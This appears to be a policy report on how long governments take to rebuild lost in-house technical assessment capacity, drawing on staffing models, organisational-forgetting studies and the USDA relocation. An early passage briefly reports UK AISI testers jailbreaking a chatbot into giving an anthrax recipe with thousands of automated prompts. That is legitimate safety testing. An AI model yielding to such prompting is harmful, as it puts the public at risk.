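# How long governments take to rebuild lost in-house technical assessment capacity

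## What technical assessment capacity is, and when it counts as rebuilt

Technical assessment capacity is a government's ability to judge a technical product, claim or risk with its own staff, tools and access. The work is in-house when government employees do it rather than contractors, outside auditors or the company under review. Most states have some of this capacity in many places, such as engineers who review reactor designs, statisticians who check drug trials and analysts who estimate what a warship will cost. States also lose it, sometimes on purpose, and some later try to rebuild it. Answers about how long that takes vary widely, partly because the cases differ and partly because "rebuilt" can mean at least four things.

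A legislature's advisers are one example of technical assessment capacity. Legislators can't easily check the executive's claims themselves, so the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995 and still has an audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). When the US Department of Agriculture decided to move two research agencies out of Washington, it compared sites using an economic analysis made with help from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. GAO later reviewed the analysis and found that the department had ignored the possible costs of interrupted work and of staff leaving, which many did.

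Safety regulators have their own reviewers. The US nuclear regulator's staff work largely from a company's design documents. By contrast, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls. Government researchers then analyse the data, publish it and set national standards.

The newest kind of in-house assessor is the AI testing team, such as the one at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for help with anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe.

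### What the capacity consists of

Most of the evidence on recovery is about people, but people can't do much without methods and tools. A crash-test engineer needs a track, for example. Methods and tools include test rigs, reference data, written procedures and, for AI, computing power. The AI Security Institute lists £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

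Assessors also need access to what they are testing. A laboratory can buy a car to test, but an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's computers, and the developer decides who gets in. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers may do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. What testers may do ranges from typing questions and reading answers ("black-box" access) to inspecting the model's internal workings and retraining it ("white-box" access). UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can also end the arrangement whenever they like, because no British law obliges them to cooperate (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). So a testing body could rehire everyone it had lost and still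 be unable to do its old work.

The last component is authority to be heard, which can be a legal power to refuse approval, a right to publish, or a fixed point in the process where decision-makers wait for the assessors' answer. UK AISI has no regulatory power, but security experts widely cited its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model. Its US counterpart (called "the US centre" here because it has changed its name twice) had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. GAO can publish its findings but can't make agencies act on them. The Department of Agriculture generally agreed with GAO's eight recommendations about the relocation, but all eight were still open in March 2025, more than two years after GAO made them.

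### Why a government might want its own

Governments buy a great deal of technical advice, often with good reason, because specialists are scarce and expensive and a ministry may need a particular one for three weeks a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep, secure access to AI companies' non-public information, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments having enough expertise and agility.

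A buyer has to know enough to tell good advice from bad. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls this being an "intelligent customer". For example, according to HSE's *Intelligent customer capability*, an organisation that hires a contractor to do a safety analysis must be able to check that the contractor is qualified and the method is suitable, ask the right questions, and understand the limits of the result. It need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

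US policy has a similar rule. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office that sets federal purchasing policy, told agencies in *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) to identify the functions they need to keep control of their own missions. For those functions, an agency must have enough trained and experienced federal employees to understand what it needs, work out alternatives and monitor its contractors. Once it has them, contractors may do much of the rest. Before the office issued this policy, about 30,000 people sent it a form letter asking it to reserve more work for federal employees, and about 240 sent a different one warning that agencies would stop making good use of the private sector.

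Both rules require less than doing the work oneself, and the disagreement about AI testing is largely over whether that is enough. One reason to require more is independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked. "Entirely" seems too strong, since UK AISI and the US centre jointly tested the cyber capability of a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the complaint fairly describes much of the field. The other reason is secrecy. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. That argument applies well to bioweapons and cyberattacks but hardly at all to most other AI risks.

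It's also unclear whether people can stay intelligent customers for long if nobody around them ever does the work. HSE ties the skill to "corporate memory", meaning what an organisation's staff remember of past work and mistakes, and therefore to staff turnover and succession planning. If that's right, a government that keeps only the lower level of skill depends on people who learned it elsewhere.

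### Four ways of losing it

Abolition is the clearest form of loss. The government closes the body and its staff disperse, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment. This report does not count a change of name as abolition, although some scholars do.

A hiring freeze shrinks a body slowly, as people retire and resign at the usual rate and nobody replaces them. At an attrition rate (the share of staff who leave in a year) of 6%, a body of 100 has about 73 people after five years, though no single year looks like a crisis. The freeze also leaves a gap that moves up through the ranks. Fifteen years after the start of a five-year freeze, nobody on the staff has between ten and fifteen years' service. US defence officials call this missing cohort the "bathtub", after its shape on a chart.

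Sudden departure follows a forced move, a mass buyout or a change of political climate. The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump* reports an analysis by the journal *Science*, which found that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health fields left US federal jobs in 2025. They were 14% of all the people with such doctorates whom the government employed at the end of 2024. At 14 research-heavy agencies, 11 left for every one who joined.

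Capacity can also be lost through delegation, when a regulator lets a company or outside body carry out tests or approvals on its behalf. This loss is the hardest to see because the regulator may keep all its staff. They read other people's test reports instead of running tests, and after enough years the ones who could have run them have retired. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy was worried about agencies that no longer had the people to manage their contractors, not about reliance on contractors in itself.

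### Four measures of recovery

The same body can recover at four different speeds, depending on what one measures:

- Headcount recovery is the time until the body has as many staff as before the loss.
- Qualified-staff recovery is the time until it has as many people able to do the work unsupervised as before. It lags behind headcount by the time to qualify, which runs from a person's hiring to the day the body lets them work alone.
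- Output recovery is the time until the quantity, speed and quality of its assessments match those before the loss.
- Experience recovery is the time until the spread of years of service among its staff resembles the old one.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a testing office has 100 qualified reviewers, each of whom completes four assessments a year, 400 in all. Half of them are long-serving, with ten or more years' service. Then 50 reviewers leave at once, 25 of them long-serving. The government does nothing for two years, then decides to rebuild, and 25 recruits arrive at the end of each of the next two years. A recruit takes three years to qualify, and until then takes up a fifth of one qualified colleague's time. Newly qualified reviewers work at four-fifths of full speed for two years. For simplicity, assume that ordinary turnover leaves the other 50 posts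 as they were, all qualified and half long-serving, and that no recruits quit.

| Measure | Before the loss | Lowest point | Years from loss to recovery | Years from decision to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| Qualified staff | 100 | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| Assessments a year | 400 | 160 | 9 | 7 |
| Staff with ten or more years' service | 50 | 25 | 13 | 11 |

A minister could truthfully announce in year four that the office was back to full strength, but its output is lowest then. Straight after the loss, the remaining 50 reviewers completed 200 assessments a year. Supervising 50 trainees takes up the equivalent of ten full-time reviewers, so the yearly total drops to 160. Even the thirteen years in the last row is slightly optimistic. The first 25 recruits reach ten years' service in year 13, which brings the number of long-serving staff back to 50. A year later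 the second batch brings it to 75, and the office then has a large group of people who will all retire at about the same time.

The measures don't always recover in the same order. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) followed two agricultural research agencies after they moved to Kansas City in September 2019. One produced fewer key reports for a while, and the other took longer to process grants. Two years after the move, workforce size and productivity had largely recovered, so output came back at about the same time as headcount. Experience had not recovered, because most of the staff were new and had served for less time than their predecessors. Perhaps recruits can learn to write economic reports and process grants faster than they can learn to review a reactor. Quality may also have dropped in ways that report counts and processing times don't measure. GAO's summary gives no separate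 figure for qualified staff, as public bodies publish how many people they employ far more often than how many can work alone.

Headcount is a less reliable measure than it looks. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees, while the institute's own website claims more than 100 technical staff, in addition to policy, operations and strategy teams. A fall in total staff also doesn't show which staff left. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of the US centre, shrank by 17% while the federal civilian workforce fell by about 10%. But across the science agencies AIP examined, the largest losses were in administration and programme management, so the loss of people who can judge a technical claim could be well above or below 17%.

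### Waiting time and rebuilding time

The two right-hand columns of the table differ by two years in every row. Those two years are the waiting time, from the loss until someone decides to rebuild and provides the money and permission to hire. The rebuilding time runs from that decision until the chosen measure is back at its old level. Waiting time depends on politics and on whether anybody has noticed the loss, while rebuilding time depends on pay, recruitment, training and how many experienced people remain to teach.

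Mixing waiting time with rebuilding time produces bad forecasts. If a legislature leaves an office shut for twenty years and then restores it in three, the twenty-three-year total is too long an estimate for a government that wants to start tomorrow, while the three-year figure omits the wait and so is a poor guide to when the capacity will exist again. There seems to have been almost no waiting time in the Kansas City case. The Department of Agriculture never planned to do without the two agencies, and gave attracting and keeping highly qualified staff as one of its reasons for moving them. The two-year recovery is therefore nearly all rebuilding time, under a department that wanted the posts filled.

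A long wait before rebuilding starts can also make the rebuilding take longer. The hypothetical office kept 50 qualified reviewers through its two idle years. After ten idle years under a freeze, it would have had far fewer, and each would have had more recruits to train. When capacity is lost through a freeze or delegation, the loss has no single date, so even the starting point is a matter of judgement.

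### Limits of the evidence

There are few cases, and there is little research even on why public bodies end. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) found only twelve usable articles among 2,393 search results, and those articles disagree about what counts as an ending. One research team counted renamings and reorganisations, and found that 58% of the bodies in its sample had ended within 23 years. By that rule, the US centre has already ended twice. Another team used a different rule and found that 71% had ended over a period of the same length. Studies of how long a government takes to replace the lost expertise are even rarer.

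Most of the cases are also American. This is probably more because the US publishes detailed personnel data and GAO auditors write up what went wrong than because other governments lose experts less often. Federal pay scales, hiring rules and security clearances affect American recovery times, so those in other countries could be shorter or longer.

Most of the cases that have been studied are bad ones. GAO was asked to review the Kansas City move after people questioned whether the agencies could still do their jobs. A six-person team that loses two members and replaces them within months is unlikely to be audited, so the published record probably makes recovery look slower than it usually is. A second bias makes recovery look faster, because researchers can only time recoveries that have happened, and any average therefore leaves out the bodies that never recovered.

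## Why expertise is lost faster than it returns: models and measured rates

The published cases lean towards recoveries that went badly, but on plausible assumptions even an office that hired steadily and lost people only to ordinary resignations and some failed training would take most of a decade to rebuild. The calculation behind this estimate also shows which of the factors a government controls affects the recovery time most.

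### A staffing model

The number of qualified staff changes for two reasons each year: some of them leave, and some trainees finish. If *a* is attrition, *p* the share of trainees who qualify and *T* the time to qualify in years, then:

qualified staff next year = (1 − *a*) × qualified staff now + *p* × the people hired *T* years before that date

Suppose an office has 100 qualified staff and 50 leave at once. It then hires 20 people at the end of each year. Attrition is 8%, three-quarters of trainees qualify, and training takes two years. (These are round numbers. Real times to qualify for nuclear reviewers and real failure rates for air traffic controllers come later.)

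No recruits qualify in the first two years, so the 50 staff who stayed fall to 46 (50 × 0.92) after one year and 42.3 (46 × 0.92) after two. Of the first 20 recruits, who arrived at the end of year 1, 15 qualify at the end of year 3, bringing the total to 53.9 (42.3 × 0.92 + 15). The same calculation repeats every year after that.

| End of year | Qualified staff | In training | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
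| 0 (just after the loss) | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 46.0 | 20 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 42.3 | 40 | 82.3 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 40 | 93.9 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 40 | 104.6 |
| 5 | 74.5 | 40 | 114.5 |
| 6 | 83.5 | 40 | 123.5 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 40 | 131.8 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 40 | 139.5 |

Headcount passes 100 in year 4, when only about 65 people can work unsupervised. Qualified staff take until year 8 to get back to where they were. (The table assumes that trainees who fail stay until the end of their training. If they all left in their first year, headcount in year 4 would be 99.6.)

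By year 8 the office employs about 140 people, including 40 trainees. If a finance ministry capped the office at its old headcount of 100, it could never get back to 100 qualified staff, because trainees would always fill some of the posts.

### Hiring, attrition and training time

Halving and doubling each number in turn shows how much it matters. The table gives the first year in which the number of qualified staff is within one of 100. In the original example, that is year 8.

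| What changes | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring (20 a year) | Never: levels off at about 94 | Year 5 |
| Attrition (8%) | Year 7 | Never: levels off at about 94 |
| Time to qualify (2 years) | Year 7 | Year 11 |

"Never" appears in the table because every combination of hiring and attrition sets a ceiling on the number of qualified staff. The office stops growing when the number who qualify each year equals the number who leave, which happens when qualified staff equal *p* × yearly hires ÷ *a*. In the example, that is 15 ÷ 0.08, or about 188 people. Halving hiring or doubling attrition lowers the ceiling to about 94, and the office then never recovers, however long it keeps recruiting at that rate.

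Hiring matters most. Too little of it can prevent recovery altogether, and raising it saves more time than any other change in the table. The share of trainees who qualify works the same way because the formula multiplies it by the number hired. If every trainee qualified, the effect would be the same as hiring about 27 people a year instead of 20. Lower attrition speeds recovery less than one might expect, but it greatly reduces the hiring needed to maintain capacity afterwards. To stay at 100 qualified staff, an office with 8% attrition must hire about 11 people a year, while one with 4% attrition needs five or six.

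Time to qualify doesn't affect the ceiling, but it delays recovery by a little more than its own length because people keep leaving in the meantime. A year spent waiting for permission to hire has exactly the same effect on the number of qualified staff as an extra year of training. Governments that want to recover quickly may find it easier to shorten the wait than the training.

A hiring cap shrinks an office as a freeze does, but more slowly. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) describes a cap the US government introduced in February 2025, which allowed one new hire for every four employees who left. Under such a cap, an office of 100 with 8% annual attrition would lose eight people and hire two in the first year. If the government kept the cap for ten years, the office would have about 54 people, some of them trainees.

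### Who trains the recruits

In practice, the remaining experts have to teach the recruits, which limits how many the office can take in. The model so far leaves this out and limits hiring only by budget.

Suppose the office can take in at most one recruit a year for every four qualified staff. With 46 qualified staff at the end of year 1, it can hire only 11 or 12 people, rather than the 20 it has budgeted for. Recovery then takes until year 12 instead of year 8. Doubling the hiring budget to 40 a year would save no time, because for most of that period the office couldn't use all of the original budget.

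The limit matters much more after a deep cut. If 75 of the 100 had left instead of 50, an office with no limit on training would recover in year 10, only two years later than in the original example. With the limit, it would take until year 20. While the limit applies, the number of qualified staff can grow by only about 9% a year and takes roughly eight years to double. Losing half of the remaining experts therefore adds about eight years to the recovery.

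That seems to be the best argument from the arithmetic for keeping a core of experts through a period of cuts, even if they are too few to do much of the work. A government could get around the limit by hiring people who are already qualified, perhaps including some who left, but that depends on how many such people exist outside it.

### How fast organisations forget

The staffing model treats any two qualified people as equal. Economists who study factories have tried to measure something closer to know-how, starting from the learning curve: the more ships or aircraft a plant has built, the fewer hours the next one takes. If a plant can learn, it can presumably also forget. The usual way to allow for that is another short formula:

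experience now = λ × experience one period ago + new experience

Experience here means past output, such as the number of ships built. If λ is 1, a ship built years ago still helps as much as one built last month. If λ is 0.9 and the period is a month, a tenth of the remaining experience is lost each month. Researchers choose the λ that best predicts the plant's measured productivity.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied forgetting at the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War, and found that it was very rapid. A summary by a writer named Hidalgo, quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, between 3% and 14% of a yard's experience would remain after a year.

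Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. He found much smaller rates of forgetting and concluded that they "may well be zero". The same second-hand summary gives his figure as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave between 48% and 69% of the original knowledge after a year. His earlier paper on the same yards, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), had found that how much they learned was uncertain too. The estimates changed once he added data on new equipment, and the yards had gained some of their speed at the expense of quality.

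Economists have had a similar argument about aircraft production. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, used labour records from Lockheed's L-1011 airliner to estimate that about 61% of the company's experience survived from one year to the next. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that economists have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations fit at least as well. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, they used data on another airliner, the MD-80, to build a model that accounted for shortages of labour and parts when output rose. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting again explained much less. They had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute, so their result doesn't settle the L-1011 case.

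None of these studies could follow individual workers, so none could separate the effect of people getting rusty from the effect of people leaving, both of which matter for a government office. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates them using records of about 613,000 ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, which identify each paramedic. It measures performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital. Dispatchers send the nearest free ambulance, so experienced paramedics are unlikely to have been assigned harder or easier patients than other paramedics.

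David and Brachet found that about 70% of an ambulance company's experience survived from one quarter to the next, a rate that leaves about 25% after a year. For paramedics who stayed, 77% of past experience still counted a quarter later, which leaves about 35% after a year. For those who left, the figures were 37% and about 2%. Turnover accounted for about 62% of the loss, and fading skills for the other 38%.

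These numbers measure lost experience, not lost ability, and fast forgetting does little harm where experience makes little difference. In the Mississippi data, a paramedic with 50% more experience was about 40 seconds faster on trips that averaged 36 minutes, so losing three-quarters of one's experience would add only about two minutes.

### From factories to expert judgement

Government assessors mostly read, test, argue and write, so professional firms are probably the closest comparison. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* examined seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". The firm also learned faster as it gained experience. Losses at car parts suppliers fall in between. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* followed 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295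 suppliers to a carmaker and found that 13% to 16% of the quality gains were lost each year. Losses were smaller for knowledge held in technology than for knowledge held in people or routines.

| Work | Source | Share of experience that still counts after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime ships, first estimate | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3–14% (from second-hand monthly rates) |
| Wartime ships, later estimate | Thompson | 48–69% (from second-hand monthly rates), possibly all |
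| Airliners | Benkard | 61%, disputed by Kleiner and colleagues |
| Ambulance runs | David and Brachet | About 25% |
| Car parts | *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* | 84–87% of quality gains |
| Architectural engineering | *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* | Virtually all |

Expert judgement may last longer than the skills of a shipyard or an ambulance crew. David and Brachet cite earlier research showing that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, and that people lose speed sooner than accuracy. Reviewing an unfamiliar design involves few fixed steps, and accuracy matters more than speed. Assessors also leave written reports that their successors can read.

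But this evidence comes from only one firm, and an engineering firm that keeps winning projects is a poor comparison for an office that has just lost half its people. If the firm kept most of its engineers, its result shows that working experts don't forget much, but not what happens when they leave. The Mississippi figures are more useful for that, although the job is very different. The company there benefited far less from what a paramedic had learned once that paramedic had left. So the staffing model, which counts only people, probably captures most of the loss.

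David and Brachet point out that new technology makes old experience less valuable, so turnover does less harm. An office that assesses a fast-changing product may lose less when a ten-year veteran leaves than an office that inspects forty-year-old reactors, but the first office will also need to retrain the people who stay.

### What turnover does to public services

For governments, the best evidence on turnover comes from Brazil, where a new mayor's party can replace many municipal employees. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where a new party barely won with towns where it barely lost. These towns should be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the change of party. Comparing all towns would be misleading, because badly run towns are more likely to vote out their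 mayor.

New parties brought in new managers and front-line staff across several services. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after a new party took office, a small effect equivalent to a pupil falling from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. Scores didn't fall in local schools that the municipality didn't run, so other problems in the town probably don't explain the drop. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

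The municipal workforce in these towns grew. A companion paper, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco's *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher where a new party had taken office, and that the hiring happened within the first few months. Headcount had more than recovered by the time the pupils did worse, and the staffing model would predict the same gap between headcount and output.

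Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that governments that have lost an election also shuffle staff and disrupt services before they leave office. A researcher who measures the loss of expertise only from the new government's arrival would miss that part of it.

Agencies may be able to limit the harm from staff turnover. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, proposes that turnover does less harm in agencies with centralised structures and standardised tasks, because these retain knowledge that would otherwise leave with the staff. The paper examines this idea using IT projects at 94 US agencies. The idea fits the finding that car-parts suppliers forgot less when knowledge was built into their technology. Technical assessors can standardise a test procedure, but probably not the decision about what to test next.

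### The US cuts of 2025

In 2025 the US government froze most civilian hiring, offered paid leave to employees who agreed to resign, and weakened job protections. Fenizia and Makridis used a quarterly survey of about 20,000 US workers to compare federal employees with state and local government employees, whom the changes didn't affect. The two groups' answers had moved in parallel before 2025.

Federal employees' job satisfaction fell by about 0.40 standard deviations in the second quarter of 2025 and was still about 0.30 below its old level in early 2026. Engagement, measured with survey questions such as whether people know what is expected of them, fell by 0.17 and then recovered about half of the loss. The share looking for another job rose by eight percentage points, but only briefly. Burnout rose most, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, among people with less than three years' service,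 and a rebuilding office would have many of them.

The survey found no meaningful change in the composition of the federal workforce. This finding and the analysis in *Science* that counted more than 10,000 departures among employees with doctorates can both be true. Ten thousand people are less than half a percent of a workforce of over two million, too few to shift its averages, even if some laboratories lost most of the people who understood a particular subject. The survey measured attitudes, not output, so it doesn't show how much assessment work the government lost.

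### Whether officials think expertise is worth acquiring

The staffing model assumes that recruits want to become experts. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, explain when they would. Learning to judge a particular kind of policy takes years of effort, and much of that knowledge has little value to other employers. Officials will make the effort only if they care about the policy, expect to keep the job long enough to use what they learn, and expect superiors to let it influence decisions. In this account, a government gets expertise by giving officials job protection and discretion, and it must accept that its experts will have strong views of their own.

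A simplified version with numbers shows how much that choice can depend on job security and influence. Suppose an official needs eight years of the satisfaction that influence brings to make up for the effort of becoming an expert. With a 95% chance of keeping the job each year, the official can expect about 20 years in post, so the effort is worthwhile. At 80%, the official can expect only five years, which is too short. Even at 95%, the effort isn't worthwhile if superiors follow only a third of the official's advice, because 20 years in post then bring less than seven years' worth of influence.

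When a government cuts a technical body, a later government can restore its budget within a year, but it can't credibly promise that the next government won't cut it again. The new recruits have the same titles and salaries as the people they replaced, but they know what happened to those people. If they think it could happen again, they have less reason to learn skills that are useful only in that office and more reason to learn skills that an outside employer would pay for, which also make it easier to leave.

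Richardson (2019), in *Politicization and Expertise*, looked for this pattern in a survey of US federal executives. Politicisation was associated with stronger intentions to leave and less investment in expertise. This supports the theory, although executives who already dislike their agency's leaders may also be quicker to call the agency politicised.

The 2025 results partly fit the theory. Satisfaction and engagement fell sharply among Democrats and independents but hardly at all among Republicans, as one would expect if officials care whether their leaders share their aims. The changes also included a new job category that makes it easier to remove employees who influence policy, which is close to a direct test of the theory's first condition. But Fenizia and Makridis found no partisan difference in who left. It may have been too early to tell, or pay, pensions and the job market may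 matter more than influence in the decision to leave.

The theory probably applies better to knowledge of one regulator's rules, past decisions and classified files than to skills that many employers value. A statistician or software tester has good reasons to keep learning even in an insecure job, so an office that relies on such people should worry more about keeping them than about motivating them to study.

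Even modest distrust could greatly slow a recovery. If it raised attrition in the original example from 8% to 12% and cut the share of recruits who become fully qualified from 75% to 60%, the ceiling on qualified staff would fall from 188 to 100. The office would still hire 20 people a year but have fewer than 90 qualified staff in year 16.

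## Two sudden losses with before-and-after records: US farm economists and air traffic controllers

Two US cases have good records from before a sudden loss of staff and for years afterwards: the 2019 move of two farm research agencies to Kansas City and the 1981 dismissal of most of the country's air traffic controllers. In both cases, the government lost more than half the staff and started hiring almost immediately, so it spent nearly all of the recovery time rebuilding. By the usual measures, the farm agencies took about two years to recover and the controller workforce took about eleven. Most of that difference seems to come from where people learn the job, but some of it comes from what each employer counted.

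### The move to Kansas City

The Economic Research Service (ERS) studies farm markets, trade, food and the rural economy, mostly with its own economists. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants for research and education. In June 2019 the Department of Agriculture gave most of their staff about four months to decide whether to move from Washington or leave their jobs.

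FERN's *USDA expected agency relocation would drive away employees* reported that summer that the move affected 547 posts, and that 146 people had agreed to go and 250 had refused. The official in charge of the agencies said the numbers were "not at all unexpected", and GAO found that the department's briefing documents, written before it chose Kansas City, had forecast losses of 65% to 75% if ERS left the Washington area. The department's savings estimate nevertheless assumed that nobody would leave. Union officials had suggested a closer city, such as Raleigh in North Carolina, so that some people could keep their jobs and commute weekly, but the department's leaders had told managers not to collect employees' views.

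GAO's audit, published in December 2022, compares personnel records, publication counts and grant dates over several years. It has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the move from those of the pandemic that began six months later. But its yearly figures, which count permanent full-time staff on 30 September, the end of the US fiscal year, are unusually complete.

| September | ERS staff | ERS economists | ERS staff with over two years' service | NIFA staff | NIFA staff with over two years' service |
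|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 317 | 194 | 250 | 321 | 275 |
| 2018 | 273 | 165 | 229 | 288 | 236 |
| 2019 | 210 | 131 | 177 | 197 | 165 |
| 2020 | 193 | 129 | 88 | 183 | 56 |
| 2021 | 246 | 168 | 83 | 246 | 51 |

Both agencies were smallest in July 2020, at about 150 people each, down from over 300 in 2016. ERS had regained its 2018 number of economists by September 2021, two years after the move. Total staff took a little longer to recover, but by June 2022 both agencies had passed their 2018 level, with 285 people at ERS and 323 at NIFA.

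Measuring from 2018 makes the recovery look more complete than it was, because ERS had already been shrinking for three years. In September 2021, it still had 13% fewer economists than in 2015. GAO reported that both agencies had regained their 2018 numbers in key positions by September 2021, but the appendix to its audit lists only 27 managers and supervisors at NIFA, down from 38 before the move. Officials told GAO that hiring suffered because too few managers remained to make the decisions.

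### Which work suffered

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal 2019 and 2020, but as many outlook reports as before. Outlook reports analyse the short-term prospects for particular crops and other commodities. ERS gave them priority because the law requires them. They also take only about four weeks to prepare, so people notice immediately if one is missing. A research report takes up to two years, and outsiders may not notice until long afterwards that nobody started one. An agency that is short of staff will protect the work with a legal deadline, so the output of that work is a poor guide to how much capacity the agency has lost.

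The number of research reports ERS published returned to normal in 2021. Since a report can take two years, work on some of the 2021 reports probably began before most of the recruits arrived, and many of the reports the recruits started would have come out after GAO's figures end. The count therefore does not show that the new staff were as good as the old.

NIFA's median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days for proposals submitted in fiscal 2018 to 235 days for those submitted in 2019. It processed proposals from 2020 faster than those from any of the previous five years. The move probably explains only part of the delay, because grants were already slowing down before it. NIFA had funded 94% of its 2015 grants by the following March, but only 65% of its 2018 grants and 53% of its 2019 grants.

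NIFA's other grants, which go to universities and states under formulas set by Congress, show more clearly how staffing affected payments. The agency lost seven of its eight budget staff in fiscal 2019. By 31 March 2020 it had made no payments on that year's 454 formula grants, whereas in earlier years it had paid at least a third of such grants by then. It hired four replacements by December 2019 and three more by March 2020, and borrowed five people part-time from another agency in the department. With these staff, it had paid nearly all the grants by the end of May, about two months late.

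NIFA's processing times are also weaker evidence that it recovered its expert judgement than they might seem, because panels of outside scientists generally review the competitive proposals. The agency could lose most of its own scientists and still get the science reviewed, whereas ERS had no such substitute for its economists.

### How the agencies hired so quickly

In fiscal 2020 NIFA hired 108 people. By the end of that year it had only 56 staff with more than two years' service, so it had hired about two recruits for each experienced employee who remained. The limit in the previous section's staffing model was one recruit for every four experienced employees. NIFA could exceed that limit because many recruits needed little teaching, since a budget officer or a biologist learns most of the job elsewhere. Both agencies were also allowed to fill certain critical posts without the usual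 scoring and ranking of applicants. They had applied for this permission in 2018 because they were already short of staff.

Remote work also helped, mostly later. The department allowed as much telework as possible from March 2020, and in November 2021 it let agencies advertise some jobs without a fixed location. NIFA officials said this seemed to attract more candidates. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022. Its total staff grew by 77 between September 2021 and June 2022, so without remote jobs it might hardly have grown. ERS hired only five people into permanently remote jobs, all in April 2022, after it had regained its economists. But about a third of ERS staff never left Washington.

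The two-year recovery is weak evidence that an agency can move to another city and rebuild there, because part of the new workforce lived elsewhere. The department's wish to rebuild also helped. Federal News Network reported that in May 2022 the agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, counted about 450 new hires at the two agencies and was aiming for a combined staff of about 750, compared with 561 in 2018.

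### Reasons to doubt the recovery

Critics of the move point out that experience had not recovered along with staff numbers and productivity. The share of ERS staff who had been there for two years or less rose from 16% before the move to 66% by September 2021, when it was 79% at NIFA. In a 2026 letter to the agriculture secretary opposing another relocation, food safety experts argued that earlier ones had left gaps in institutional knowledge and made the department less effective, according to Farm Policy News' *USDA Moves Forward with Mandatory Relocation Despite Pushback*.

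A rough calculation suggests that ERS might have regained its 2018 number of staff with more than two years' service, 229, four to five years after the move. ERS lost about 8% of its staff in fiscal 2021. If it kept losing people at that rate, about 208 of those employed in September 2021 would still have been there two years later, all with more than two years' service, and the total would have passed 229 during the following year. Two years is not much experience, though, and no one hired after the move could have ten years' service before late 2029.

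Some of ERS's work doesn't appear in publication counts, and GAO's measures would miss a decline in it. Dawn Thilmany, an agricultural economist who was a visiting scholar at ERS, told NewsNation (*Trump plan to move USDA spurs brain drain fears*) that many ERS groups did so much policy analysis that they resembled Congress's own research service. Staffers would call and expect an answer within 48 hours. Thilmany thought being near policymakers mattered more for those groups than being near farmers. Such quick answers require someone who already knows the subject, and they are probably the closest ERS comes to judging a claim on demand.

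Staff in 2021 seem to have been satisfied. In the Best Places to Work rankings, which use a survey of federal employees, ERS's score for engagement and satisfaction fell from 67 in 2018 to 37 in 2019, then rose to 79 in 2021. NIFA's score went from 45 to 20 to 70 over the same years. These scores are evidence against the worry that recruits hired after a purge will be wary and uncommitted, although people who had chosen Kansas City or remote work had less to complain about than those who had received an ultimatum.

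### The second move

The agencies had only a few years to build on their recovery before the government-wide cuts of 2025. Douglas (2026), in *US farm agency staff warn trade, research, aid programs at risk*, reported that more than 15,000 people left the Department of Agriculture during those cuts. NOTUS's *USDA Workers Don't Plan to Stay on the Job as Offices Relocate* put the loss at 21,000 since President Trump returned to office. Both figures cover the whole department, which has about 77,000 staff, not just ERS and NIFA.

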